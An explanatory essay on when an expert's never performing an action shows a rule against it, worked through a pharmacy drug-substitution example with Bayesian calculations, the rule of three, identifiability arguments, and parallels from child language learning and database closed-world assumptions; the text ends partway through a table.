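# Forbidden or never encountered: what an expert's data show about behaviour the expert never produced

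## What can it mean that an expert never did something?

Expert data are records of what a competent agent did, which engineers use to train or constrain another agent. The records seldom show why the expert never took a particular action. A rule may forbid the action, or the situation that calls for it may never have come up.

In a simple example, a company trains an assistant on 10,000 pharmacy records, each with a prescription and the drug the pharmacist dispensed. Drugs A and B treat the same complaint, but the pharmacist never gives B in place of A in these records. A rule may forbid the substitution, or A may never have been out of stock, so the pharmacist had no reason to consider B. After the assistant goes into use, A runs out while a patient is waiting, and the assistant has to decide whether to give B.

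The *behaviour in question* is the action that never appears in the expert data and whose status the learner wants to know, here the substitution. Its *non-production* is its absence from the data. An *eliciting context* is a kind of situation in which the behaviour would be natural, here a patient needing A on a day when A has run out. An *opportunity* arises when the eliciting context occurs and the pharmacist is able to perform the behaviour, which here requires a box of B in the building. *Coverage* is the range of situations in the expert data and how often each occurs. Ten thousand records can still have poor coverage if, for example, they all come from one well-supplied branch.

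A *constraint* is a rule that excludes certain states or actions whatever reward they would bring. A constraint against the substitution would apply even though B would have cured the patient and saved a second visit. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) is about inferring such rules from demonstrations, each of which is one recorded run of the expert at work. It uses constraints to describe how the behaviour in the demonstrations differs from what the task model alone would allow. This definition is workable, but the difference also includes everything the expert had no occasion to do.

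### When non-production counts against a behaviour

Three things must hold before the missing substitution is evidence of a rule. The eliciting context must have occurred, because if A never ran out, a pharmacist who may substitute and one who may not will leave identical files. The behaviour must have been available, because a pharmacist with no B on the shelf cannot give it to anyone. Finally, an expert who was free to substitute must have been likely to do so. A pharmacist who is allowed to substitute but always prefers to send patients to the branch across the road will also never substitute.

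Zhao (2026), in *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence*, a preprint on language learning, makes nearly the same division for speech. A learner may never hear an expression because the language excludes it, because people rarely need to convey that meaning, or because speakers prefer another way of putting it. Zhao treats these as competing statistical explanations for the same absence. Zhao does not list availability separately, presumably because a speaker with something to say always has the words available, whereas a pharmacist depends on deliveries.

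| What happened during the 10,000 records | What the missing substitution shows |
|---|---|
| A never ran out. | Nothing about a rule. The eliciting context did not occur. |
| A ran out, but B was not on the shelf. | Nothing about a rule. The need arose, but the pharmacist could not have met it with B. |
| A ran out, B was on the shelf, and the pharmacist phoned the doctor. | Some evidence of a rule, and more of it the likelier a pharmacist free to substitute would have been to do so. |

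Something other than a rule could explain even the phone call. The pharmacist may be cautious by temperament, or the doctor may work down the corridor and like to be asked. One call is weak evidence of a rule, but forty calls in forty shortages are hard to explain by a passing mood, though a firm habit at the pharmacy would still explain them. One can use probability to calculate how much each missed chance should count. If there is a rule, the call is also a clue to what it allows. Perhaps the pharmacist may give B once the doctor agrees, in which case the constraint "never B for A" would be too strict.

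A file that lists only prescriptions and the drugs dispensed may look the same for every row of the table, because stock levels and phone calls are recorded in another system or not at all.

### Why imitation learning needs an answer

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define imitation learning as a way for an agent to acquire a policy (a mapping from situations to actions) by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, together called the expert. The most direct method, behavioural cloning, trains a model to predict what the expert did in each recorded situation, such as what the pharmacist did with a given prescription. This reduces the model's error on situations the expert was actually in. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), which reports a driving experiment, explains that once the copy is driving,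 its own small errors carry it into states the expert never demonstrated, so a low error on recorded driving is necessary for competence but does not establish it. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) warns that a cloned policy "may hallucinate actions" in states that the demonstrations do not represent. If A never ran out during the 10,000 records, the assistant is in such a state when it finds the shelf empty. Nothing in its training bore directly on the substitution, so whether it gives B or declines to depends on how the model happens to generalise.

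Examples of wrong dispensing, marked as wrong, would also help, but the file almost certainly has none, because no pharmacy will give patients the wrong drug to create training data. *LATMOS* (2025), a method by which robots learn tasks from sequences of observations, assumes that only successful demonstrations are available, because there are far more ways to do a task badly than to do it well, and because staging failures in a place like a hospital would be too dangerous.

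Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list as one attraction of imitation that a learned policy can handle situations the expert never covered, provided they share some structure with those it did. Suppose the pharmacy's file contains plenty of shortages of other drugs, and the pharmacist handed over the nearest equivalent each time. An assistant that has learned this pattern will also substitute B when A runs out, and it has the same grounds for doing so whatever the reason the pair is missing from the file. The substitution is right and useful if the pair is missing only because A never ran out, but it harms somebody if the pair is missing because B is dangerous for many of the people who take A.

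### Children and the sentences nobody says

Researchers on child language were the first to study this problem at length, because children make the same kind of extension with verbs. A child who hears *the ball rolled* and *the man rolled the ball* may form a rule that any verb used in the first pattern can also be used in the second. *Preemption versus Entrenchment*, an article on how children give up the resulting errors, describes a paradox. Many verbs that a child has not yet heard in the second pattern can be used in it as soon as the need arises (*the car moved*, hence *Mummy moved the car*), while others cannot, even though both kinds are equally absent from what the child has heard in that pattern.

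Children make grammatical errors such as *Mom laughed the baby*, an example from Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*. They eventually stop, although the adults around them rarely correct their grammar systematically. Children make similar errors with the prefix *un-*. *Children Use Statistics and Semantics in the Retreat from Overgeneralization* lists *unhate* and *uncapture* among them, and rejects the idea that correction could fully explain why children stop making such errors.

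Linguists call the information that a sentence is not part of the language *negative evidence*. MacWhinney (2004) explains why its absence seemed so serious, using an argument from the learnability theorist E. M. Gold. According to this argument, a learner whose grammar is too general can correct it if an informant marks every bad sentence as bad, but not if the learner receives only acceptable sentences, because nothing in those sentences shows which rules are too broad. The assistant's 10,000 records are the same kind of input, since they all show acceptable dispensing.

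This difficulty became known as the "no negative evidence" problem, after which Bowerman titled a chapter, *The 'no negative evidence' problem* (1988). One proposed solution is that children are born with the restrictions. According to *On Certain Substitutes for Negative Data*, the reasoning is that if children have no access to negative evidence, then universal grammar (the supposed inborn framework of language) presumably does not offer them choices that only such evidence could settle. Bowerman (1983), in *How do children avoid constructing an overly general grammar*, had already checked proposals of this kind against records of what children say. For the assistant, the equivalent of an inborn restriction would be a list of forbidden substitutions that its builders wrote by hand. This works only for the substitutions on the list, and it makes no use of the file.

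Another proposal treats the missing sentences themselves as evidence. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) distinguishes direct evidence, which explicitly targets the correct hypothesis, from indirect evidence, which requires the learner to infer something from context or from which forms occur together. Absence can at best be indirect negative evidence. Yang (2015), in *Negative Knowledge from Positive Evidence*, describes this strategy as frequently invoked and illustrates it with the phrase *the asleep cat*, which English speakers do not say. If a learner keeps hearing *the cat that is asleep* but never *the asleep cat*, the absence may be a clue that something is wrong with the shorter phrase.

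This is a good example because it meets all the conditions that the pharmacy may fail to meet. Whenever someone says *the cat that is asleep*, there is a sleeping cat to talk about, the speaker has the words *asleep* and *cat*, and a speaker who was free to say *the asleep cat* would surely do so now and then. Like the phone call to the doctor, the longer phrase shows that the need arose and that the speaker met it in another way. But if the learner has heard an adjective only twice, it can't conclude anything from never having heard that adjective directly in front of *cat*.

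### Closed and open worlds

Database researchers treat any statement missing from a database as false under the *closed-world assumption* and as unknown under the *open-world assumption*. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a small file on Marie Curie. The file has no entry for Australian citizenship, so the closed-world answer to whether she was an Australian citizen is "no", which is correct, and the open-world answer is "unknown". But the file also lists her Nobel Prize in Physics and omits the one in Chemistry, so the closed-world assumption leads to the false conclusion that she never won the Chemistry prize.

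Razniewski and colleagues find both policies badly flawed. The open-world assumption never allows the answer "no", while the closed-world assumption gives "no" in cases where one should withhold judgement. A closed-world assistant treats every unrecorded act as forbidden, so it refuses to substitute B, but it also refuses to dispense a drug that came on the market last week. An open-world assistant never learns a prohibition from the file, however many shortages the pharmacist handled without substituting B.

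The closed-world assumption also requires an extra inference when it is applied to expert data rather than a database. With a staff list, the only step is from "not recorded" to "not so", and a complete list justifies it. With the pharmacist, the first step is from "not recorded" to "never happened", and the second is from "never happened" to "must not happen". A complete dispensing file justifies only the first. Even if an audit of all 10,000 records found no errors, it would not show whether a rule forbids what the pharmacist never did.

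Partial closed-world assumptions fall between the extremes, treating some parts of the database as complete and leaving the rest open. In one version, if the database holds at least one entry of a given kind for a person, it is assumed to hold them all. One recorded award then implies that the person has no others, but an empty entry for pets doesn't show whether the person has any. Razniewski and colleagues report that this works very well for attributes such as birthplace, which have a single answer. Whether someone has had more spouses than the database lists remains hard to predict, even for a method that combines several such clues. Applied to the pharmacy, the rule would be that once the file shows some response to a shortage of A, any response it doesn't show is forbidden. This is at least better than treating the whole file as complete, because it draws no conclusion when no shortage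 occurred. But it assumes that a shortage has one right response, as a person has one birthplace. If phoning the doctor and giving B are both acceptable and the pharmacist just prefers to phone, the rule wrongly forbids giving B.

People do not seem to follow either policy in every case. Hsu and Griffiths (2016), in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, taught adults a small invented language with four verbs and three possible word orders. One verb appeared 18 times in grammatical sentences with the first word order and never with the second. All participants saw the same sentences and learned which were grammatical. Some were told that an adult speaker of the language produced the grammatical sentences and a child produced the ungrammatical ones. The others guessed whether each sentence was grammatical and were then given the answer. Participants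 in the speaker condition overwhelmingly judged the missing combination ungrammatical, while most of those in the guessing condition accepted it. Hsu and Griffiths had predicted this difference because a speaker can draw on the whole language, so a combination the speaker never uses is evidence that it is ungrammatical, whereas test items could have come from anywhere, so a combination may be missing only because the test left it out. The two groups had the same information about the verb and differed only in how they thought the sentences had been generated. The assistant's 10,000 records don't include that information.

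## How much does non-production show when the opportunities are known?

If the pharmacy also kept a stock log, the company could match it against the 10,000 dispensing records and count the times A had run out while B was on the shelf. This count is n, the number of opportunities to substitute, and the pharmacist took none of them. How much this should lower the company's confidence that the rules allow the substitution depends on the *use rate* r, the probability that the pharmacist would substitute at a given opportunity if the rules allowed it.

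### The calculation

If a rule forbids the substitution and the pharmacist always obeys, the file will contain no substitution however often A runs out, so the probability of what the company saw is 1. If the rules allow it, the pharmacist passes up each opportunity with probability 1 − r, and passes up all n of them with probability (1 − r)^n, provided that each decision is independent of the others. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, the company should multiply its odds by the ratio of these two probabilities:

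odds of permission afterwards = odds of permission beforehand × (1 − r)^n

The odds of permission are the probability that the rules allow the substitution divided by the probability that they forbid it.

Suppose the company starts with even odds that substitution is permitted, a probability of 0.5, and thinks that a pharmacist who was free to substitute would do so in three shortages out of ten. One missed opportunity multiplies the odds by 0.7 and lowers the probability of permission to 0.41. Five lower it to 0.14, and ten to about 0.03. But if such a pharmacist would substitute in only one shortage out of fifty, ten missed opportunities leave the probability at 0.45, and it would take about 177 to reach 0.03.

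| Stock-outs of A with B on the shelf | Probability of permission, r = 0.3 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 50 | under 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.27 |
| 100 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.12 |

More records change the probability only if they contain more stock-outs of A, because the formula does not include the total number of records. If A never ran out, n is 0, the multiplier is 1, and the probability stays at 0.5 whether there are ten thousand records or ten million.

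The starting odds matter too. If the company knows that regulators allow nine in ten substitutions of this general kind, its starting odds are 9 to 1 in favour of permission. Ten missed opportunities at r = 0.3 then leave the probability of permission at 0.20 rather than 0.03.

A quick check is to multiply n by r, which gives the number of substitutions the company should expect if the rules allow them. With ten stock-outs and r = 0.3, the expected number is three, so seeing none is surprising. With r = 0.02 it is only 0.2, so seeing none is the usual result.

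The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose the rules allow the substitution, half of all pharmacists make it in 60% of shortages, and the other half always phone the doctor. The average use rate is still 0.3. But the company has watched only one pharmacist, and if that pharmacist always phones, even a thousand shortages will include no substitution. The chance of seeing none if substitution is permitted therefore never falls below one half, and the probability of permission levels off at about one third. Watching ten pharmacists through one shortage each without a substitution would have lowered it to 0.03. So a firm habit at one pharmacy could still explain forty phone calls in forty shortages.

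### Experts who break rules

Real pharmacists sometimes break rules. Let e be the *violation rate*, the probability that the pharmacist makes the substitution at a given opportunity although a rule forbids it. Each missed opportunity then multiplies the odds of permission by (1 − r)/(1 − e), because non-production is no longer certain under a rule. With r = 0.3 and e = 0.05, the multiplier is about 0.74 instead of 0.7, and ten missed opportunities lower the probability of permission from 0.5 to 0.045 instead of 0.03.

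This correction is small, but it grows as e approaches r. If pharmacists give B in three shortages out of ten whether or not a rule forbids it, the multiplier is 1 and the file contains no evidence either way. If e were larger than r, which would require a rule that made people more likely to do what it forbids, non-production would be evidence for permission.

Violations also make a single substitution weaker evidence of permission. If nobody ever breaks the rule, one substitution in the file proves that substitution is permitted. With e = 0.05, one substitution multiplies the odds of permission by r/e, or 6, and raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.86. This is still a much larger change than the drop from 0.5 to 0.42 after a missed opportunity. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, derive the same asymmetry for tests in general. They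 call the probability of a positive result when the hypothesis is true the test's sensitivity, and the probability of a negative result when it is false the test's selectivity. For one stock-out, these are r and 1 − e. Starting from even odds, a positive result is more convincing than a negative one if selectivity is higher than sensitivity and the two add up to more than 1. Many clinical and psychological tests meet these conditions, and so does the pharmacist's case, with a selectivity of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.3.

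### The rule of three

A company that doesn't know r can still put an upper bound on the pharmacist's production rate, which is the share of opportunities in which the pharmacist substitutes, for whatever reason. If no substitution has turned up in n opportunities, the 95% upper bound is the rate p at which n opportunities would have had only a 5% chance of passing without a substitution, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n.

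Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for series of more than 30 patients. The rule is a little rough for ten stock-outs, giving 30% when the exact bound is 26%. For forty, it gives 7.5%, close to the exact 7.2%. The company would need 300 stock-outs without a substitution to lower the bound to 1%.

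Using all 10,000 records as n is an easy mistake. It gives a bound of 0.03% on the share of all prescriptions that end in the substitution. If A seldom ran out, that share would be tiny even for a pharmacist who substituted at every chance. What the company can conclude without the stock log is a separate problem.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a medical case that shows how loose the bound can be. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the new agent's risk at 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one, while the best-fitting rate is zero. These data do not justify concluding that the new agent is worse or that it is harmless.

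### Why a low rate is not a prohibition

Suppose the company does collect 300 stock-outs and can be fairly sure that the pharmacist substitutes in fewer than 1% of shortages. The true rate could still be half a percent, as we would expect from a pharmacist who strongly prefers to phone the doctor and gives B only when the doctor is unreachable and the patient cannot wait. The rules allow those few substitutions, and they may be the most useful ones the pharmacist makes. An assistant that treats the 1% bound as a ban will turn those patients away.

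The bound applies to frequency. To infer a rule from it, the company has to compare how well each explanation predicts the misses, which requires a value for r.

The company cannot estimate the use rate r from the misses. The best-fitting rate is zero, and with r = 0 the multiplier is 1, so no number of missed opportunities would count as evidence of a rule. If the company uses the upper bound instead, it sets r at the rate that makes n misses 5% likely, so the multiplier is about 0.05 whether n is 40 or 4,000. Both results follow from how the company chose r, so neither is evidence about the pharmacist. The company needs to estimate r from other data, such as what pharmacists do with comparable drugs.

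Spreading belief evenly over all possible values of r avoids choosing a single value, but it puts half of one's belief on use rates above 0.5, which is already a strong opinion about pharmacists. With an even spread, the chance of n misses for a permitted substitution averages 1/(n + 1). Starting from even odds, the probability of permission then becomes 1/(n + 2), which is 0.08 after ten stock-outs and 0.01 after a hundred. The Jeffreys prior, another common way of expressing ignorance, puts more weight near 0 and 1 and gives 0.15 after ten stock-outs and 0.05 after a hundred. Winkler and colleagues warn that when the event has never occurred, priors that are supposed to be neutral lead to quite different answers. For the contrast agent they prefer a prior based on the old agent's record, with an average risk of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without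 a reaction, the upper bound is then 0.11%, not 1.8%.

They also warn against choosing a high rate to be cautious. One of them had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no earlier positives. A cautious upper bound on the false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%. An average estimate, based on what experts knew of the test, put it at 5.3%, so the cautious bound made the danger to the child look smaller. In the pharmacy, too, neither direction is safe for everyone, because the company will infer rules that don't exist if r is too high and miss rules that protect patients if r is too low.

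### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

The formula conflicts with the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, used the slogan when United Nations inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Stephens (2011) argues in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* that it is false whenever someone has looked for evidence and three conditions hold.

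- *Uncertainty.* The person is not already certain of the hypothesis.
- *Genuine evidence.* The thing the person looked for is likelier to turn up if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.
- *Total evidence.* The person takes account of everything else they know, including anything that breaks the link between the hypothesis and its usual signs.

Stephens gives the example of a cabin in the snow. Bear tracks are more likely if a bear has come by, so finding them would make a visit more probable, and looking without finding any must make it less probable. This is because the probability before looking is an average of the probabilities one would hold after each result, weighted by how likely each result is, so if one result would raise the probability, the other must lower it. But someone who never looks outside won't see tracks whether or not a bear came, and learns nothing from not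 seeing any. The same is true of someone whose friend at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks.

For the pharmacist, the hypothesis is that the rules allow the substitution, and the evidence to look for is a substitution in the file. The condition of genuine evidence holds if B was on the shelf during at least one stock-out and r is greater than e. Without a stock-out, the pharmacist had no occasion to substitute, so the lack of substitutions in the file is not evidence about the rules. The same would be true if the billing system entered every substitute under the name of the drug on the prescription, because the file would then hide them all. If the system hid only half the substitutions, the company would have to halve r, say from 0.3 to 0.15. Ten stock-outs with no recorded substitution would then lower the probability of permission to 0.16 rather than 0.03.

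There is often a way to check for this. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* describes a shopper who sniffs a mandarin to make sure their nose is working, smells no durian, a strongly scented fruit, and concludes that the shop has none. The company can make a similar check by looking in the file for substitutions of other drugs. If there are none, although staff remember making them, the missing substitution of B means very little.

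Stephens's argument establishes the direction in which belief should change but, as he says, not the size of the change, and he gives no threshold below which the evidence becomes negligible. The expected number of substitutions is a reasonable guide to the size. If it is 0.01, non-production moves a probability of 0.5 to about 0.498, which is too small a change to act on. If it is 3, the odds fall to a twentieth or less of their previous value. Negligible amounts can add up, since a single missed opportunity at r = 0.02 is almost no evidence but 177 independent ones are strong evidence. If r were 1, a single missed opportunity would prove that a rule existed. This is the deductive version of the argument, which Stephens takes from the philosopher Douglas Walton: if it were true I would have evidence, I have none, so it is false.

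An absence carries no weight when both explanations predict it equally well. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, give Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot in orbit round the Sun, too small for anyone to detect. We would see nothing whether or not the teapot was there. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, explain in a similar way why "nobody has proved that ghosts don't exist" is a poor argument for ghosts, while "no toxic effects appeared in the tests" can be a good argument that a drug is safe. The two arguments have the same logical form, but the one for ghosts is weaker because we have no test that would be likely to detect a ghost, and we thought ghosts improbable to begin with.

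In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to the view that absence counts only when one would strongly expect to find the evidence. Scientists who study the deep past routinely appeal to missing evidence, although what they look for would seldom have survived. Brewer explains that these appeals give them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. Stephens's conditions allow for such weak evidence, because they require only that the expectation be higher under the hypothesis than without it. Still, guiding investigation, as Brewer describes, is a sensible use for weak evidence. Noticing that B never replaces A is a good reason to find the stock log, even if it is a poor reason to program a ban.

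### Do people weigh absences this way?

People seem to follow the calculation, at least in outline. *Learning absence exceptions to general rules* (Hsu and Chater, 2009) gives the example of men who wear blue or brown ties to a weekly dinner. A man who never wears one of the usual colours is much harder to notice than one who turns up in red, but he should be easier to spot if the colour he avoids is the common one. If the others wear blue 80% of the time, a man would go ten dinners without blue by chance about once in ten million times, and ten dinners without brown about once in nine. Hsu and Chater also report a computer-based experiment in which people learned such exceptions from positive examples alone, in line with the statistical prediction.

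*When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017) reports two experiments on the company's question of whether an event never happens or is possible but has not happened yet. The experimenters varied how much people should have expected the absence. A Bayesian analysis predicts that an improbable absence, such as ten dinners without blue, should stand out more. Participants dismissed some absences as coincidence and took others as signs of a real pattern, consistent with a simple Bayesian model. People should therefore find the pharmacist's ten missed opportunities meaningful if they think pharmacists usually substitute, and accidental if they think pharmacists hardly ever do.

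Studies of arguments about public questions have similar results. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) proposed that textbook examples of this fallacy are weak inductive arguments rather than unsound ones, and their experiment showed that people distinguish between one failed test and fifty. Hahn and colleagues then had 73 people read short dialogues on subjects such as privatising public transport and rate, from 0 to 10, how convinced a character should be. Arguments from a reliable source averaged 5.58 and those from an unreliable one 3.21. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27, a small difference in the predicted direction. The experiment tested only the direction of these effects, so it does not show that people get the amounts right.

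Their other experiment bears on the closed-world assumption. If the organiser of a staff picnic says that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming, confidence that he is coming should depend on how many people have replied. If nobody has replied, the remark is no evidence that he is coming, and if everyone has, it is equivalent to a yes, so closure here is a matter of degree. Hahn and colleagues gave 72 students arguments of this kind about a library catalogue, hospital notes, a newspaper archive and a train timetable, and the ratings varied with the source. For the library book, the argument that something was true because the catalogue did not deny it scored 6.16, while the argument that it was false because the catalogue did not mention it scored only 4.0.

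The closest numerical match between a model's predictions and people's judgements comes from a task about silence. Young and colleagues asked 325 people what to conclude when a politician ignored a question about whether a tax reform had worked. The politician was either the finance minister or a junior member of parliament with no role in finance, and the question came either in parliament, where lying was illegal, or in the street. People concluded less from the junior member's silence than from the minister's. A separate group of 49 estimated how biased, how expert and how constrained each politician would be. A Bayesian model using these estimates explained 98% of the variation in the average judgements across eight conditions. Averages hide a good deal of disagreement between individuals, so this does not mean that each participant reasoned like the model.

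## What is lost when nobody recorded whether the chance arose?

Suppose the pharmacy never kept a stock log. The company still has its 10,000 records, each showing a prescription and the drug dispensed, but it can't tell whether A ran out a hundred times or never.

The *opportunity rate*, q, is the probability that a recorded occasion contains an opportunity. If the rules allow the substitution, a record will show it with probability q × r, because an opportunity must arise and the pharmacist must take it. Zhao uses the same product for speech, where q is the chance that a speaker has a reason to convey a given meaning and r is the chance that the speaker then picks a given expression for it.

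### Two pharmacies with the same count

We can start with a file that contains some substitutions, so the rules clearly allow them. In one pharmacy, A is out of stock for 1% of prescriptions, and the pharmacist gives B in 30% of those cases. In another, A is out of stock for 10% of prescriptions, and the pharmacist gives B in 3% of those cases. Each pharmacist therefore substitutes B in 0.3% of all prescriptions, or about 30 times in 10,000 records. An assistant that copies the first pharmacist should give B in 30% of shortages, and one that copies the second should do so in 3%, but the company cannot tell from the number of substitutions which pharmacist it has recorded.

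A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. The product qr is identifiable from the count, but q and r individually are not. The count does limit them a little, because neither rate can be more than 1. If the product is 0.003, for example, neither rate can be less than 0.003.

Zhao expresses this with a Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely a set of data can determine several unknown quantities at once. The source is a single-author preprint, so the algebra is worth redoing, and it takes only a few steps. For a yes-or-no event with probability θ, N independent occasions carry information N/(θ(1 − θ)) about θ. Here θ = qr. A small change in q changes θ by r times as much, and a small change in r changes θ by q times as much. To get the information about q and r, one multiplies the information about θ by these sensitivities,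 taken in pairs:

| | q | r |
|---|---|---|
| **q** | r² | qr |
| **r** | qr | q² |

Every entry is then multiplied by N/(qr(1 − qr)). The result agrees with the matrix in the preprint when q and r are strictly between 0 and 1.

The second row is the first row multiplied by q/r, so the matrix has rank one. The data therefore give information about only one combination of the two rates, their product. Raising q by a tiny percentage and lowering r by the same percentage changes neither the product nor the probability of the records.

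More records do not help separate q from r, because increasing the number of occasions, N, only multiplies the whole information matrix. Zhao's numerical example has 128 occasions with q = 0.35 and r = 0.60. Their product is 0.21, the same as for q = 0.70 and r = 0.30. The information is about 372 in the most informative direction and exactly zero in the direction at right angles to it. The second figure would still be zero with 128 million occasions. Recording whether each occasion contained an opportunity makes both rates identifiable.

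### When the count is zero

The company's file contains no substitutions, which leaves even more room for disagreement. When the product of the two rates is zero, it sets no lower limit on either rate, and a prohibition would also explain the absence of substitutions.

The rule of three, applied to all 10,000 records, gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the product qr. It doesn't limit either rate alone, because the other could be close to zero.

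To find the probability of permission, the company has to allow for not knowing how many shortages there were. A single record lacks a substitution if no opportunity arose, which has probability 1 − q, or if one arose and the pharmacist passed it up, which has probability q(1 − r). These add up to 1 − qr. If the records are independent, the chance that all N of them lack a substitution is (1 − qr)^N. This number takes the place of (1 − r)^n, the multiplier the company could use when it knew the number of opportunities. With r = 0.3, 10,000 records and even starting odds, the results are:

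| Opportunity rate q | Expected opportunities | Chance of no substitution if permitted | Probability of permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 100 | under one in ten trillion | practically nil |

Two analysts at the company could read the same file and agree about the pharmacist's habits, but still disagree about whether a rule exists. One, who thinks A runs out once in 10,000 prescriptions, is almost undecided. The other, who thinks it runs out once in a hundred, is certain that there is a rule. Their disagreement is about deliveries, which the dispensing file doesn't record.

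An expected number of opportunities is also slightly weaker evidence than a counted number. Ten counted shortages at r = 0.3 lower the probability that the behaviour is permitted to 0.03, while ten expected shortages lower it only to 0.05, because there may have been only six or seven.

### The floor

If the company knew that q was 0.0001, it could collect more records. A million of them would contain about a hundred opportunities, and finding no substitutions would be overwhelming evidence of a rule. But the company doesn't know that q is above zero in its data, because every record may come from a branch that never runs out of A.

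Let w be the probability the company gives to this, that the eliciting context never occurs in these data however many there are. Let p be the starting probability that the rules allow the substitution, and assume that stock levels have nothing to do with what the rules say. If the substitution is permitted, the file can lack it in either of two ways:

- The context never occurs. This has probability w, and the file is then certain to contain no substitutions.
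- The context does occur, with probability 1 − w, and the pharmacist happened never to substitute. The chance of this shrinks towards zero as the records accumulate.

The total chance of seeing no substitutions, L, is therefore always at least w. Under a rule that the pharmacist always obeys, the chance is 1. By Bayes' theorem the probability of permission is pL/(pL + 1 − p), which rises and falls with L, so it can never be lower than

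pw/(pw + 1 − p).

When p and w are both 0.5, this floor is 0.25/0.75, or one third. Zhao briefly notes the same effect for a learner who gives some probability to a usage rate of exactly zero.

| Probability w that the context never occurs in the data | Floor, p = 0.5 | Floor, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.89 |

The dispensing records, however many there are, cannot multiply the odds of permission by less than w. Two recorded shortages at r = 0.3 multiply them by 0.49. A company with w = 0.5 would therefore learn slightly more from two recorded shortages than from an unlimited number of dispensing records.

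The figure of one third comes from counting the possibilities. The rules may allow or forbid the substitution, and A may sometimes run out or never run out, which gives four combinations, each with a starting probability of one quarter. Unlimited records without a substitution rule out only the combination in which the rules allow it and A sometimes runs out. The other three are now equally probable, and the rules allow the substitution in one of them. The records also raise the probability that A never runs out from one half to two thirds, so part of what looked like evidence about the rule was evidence about the supply of A.

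The probability of permission also levelled off at about one third, by the same arithmetic, for the pharmacist who might have a firm habit of phoning the doctor. The remedy there was to watch other pharmacists, but that won't help here if they work in equally well-supplied branches.

If pharmacists sometimes break the rule, more records without a substitution can weaken the evidence that the rule exists. Suppose the company thinks it equally likely that q is 0 or 0.01, and knows that pharmacists make a forbidden substitution in 5% of shortages. After 1,000 records without a substitution, the probability of permission has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.40, but after 10,000 it is back up to 0.498. If A had run out a hundred times, somebody would almost certainly have given B, with or without a rule. A file with no substitutions therefore suggests that A never ran out, in which case the file has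 no bearing on the rule.

It can be reasonable to give some probability to a shortage rate of exactly zero, even though every drug runs out eventually, because w concerns only these records and a branch can close before its first shortage. A very low rate also has almost the same effect as zero in a file of any realistic size. If q is one in ten million and r is 0.3, the company should expect 0.0003 substitutions in 10,000 records if the rules allow them. A company that spreads its belief smoothly over low rates, with no probability at exactly zero, escapes the floor in theory, but the evidence can accumulate so slowly that the difference hardly matters in practice.

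### One branch or sixteen

How slowly the evidence accumulates depends on where the records come from. Suppose the company checks weekly files, each of which would have an average probability of 0.2 of containing the substitution if the rules allowed it. That average already combines the opportunity rate and the use rate. Suppose also that the company finds no substitutions, whether it checks sixteen weeks at one branch or one week at each of sixteen branches.

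In a crude version, half of all branches never run out of A, and the other half would show a substitution in 40% of weeks if it were permitted. Sixteen weeks without a substitution at one branch would then have a probability of just over 0.5, because there is an even chance that the company picked a branch that never runs out. If the company instead observed sixteen randomly chosen branches for one week each, the probability of seeing no substitution would be 0.8^16, or 0.028, because each branch has a 0.8 chance of showing none that week.

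This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Let X be the chance that a branch gets through a week without a substitution. The chance of seeing no substitution in two weeks at one branch is the average of X², while for one week at each of two branches it is the square of the average of X. The average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, and the difference is the variance, which measures how much branches differ. Zhao proves the general case, for any split of the observations and any spread of rates. The split makes no difference only if all branches are alike.

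The preprint also calculates the case of sixteen absences when rates vary smoothly around an average of 0.2. The table gives the chance of finding no substitutions if they are permitted, so lower numbers are stronger evidence of a rule.

| What the company assumes | Sixteen weeks at one branch | One week at each of sixteen branches |
|---|---|---|
| Every branch has the same known rate | 0.028 | 0.028 |
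| Branches differ around a known average | 0.234 | 0.028 |
| Branches differ and the average is uncertain too | 0.379 | 0.200 |

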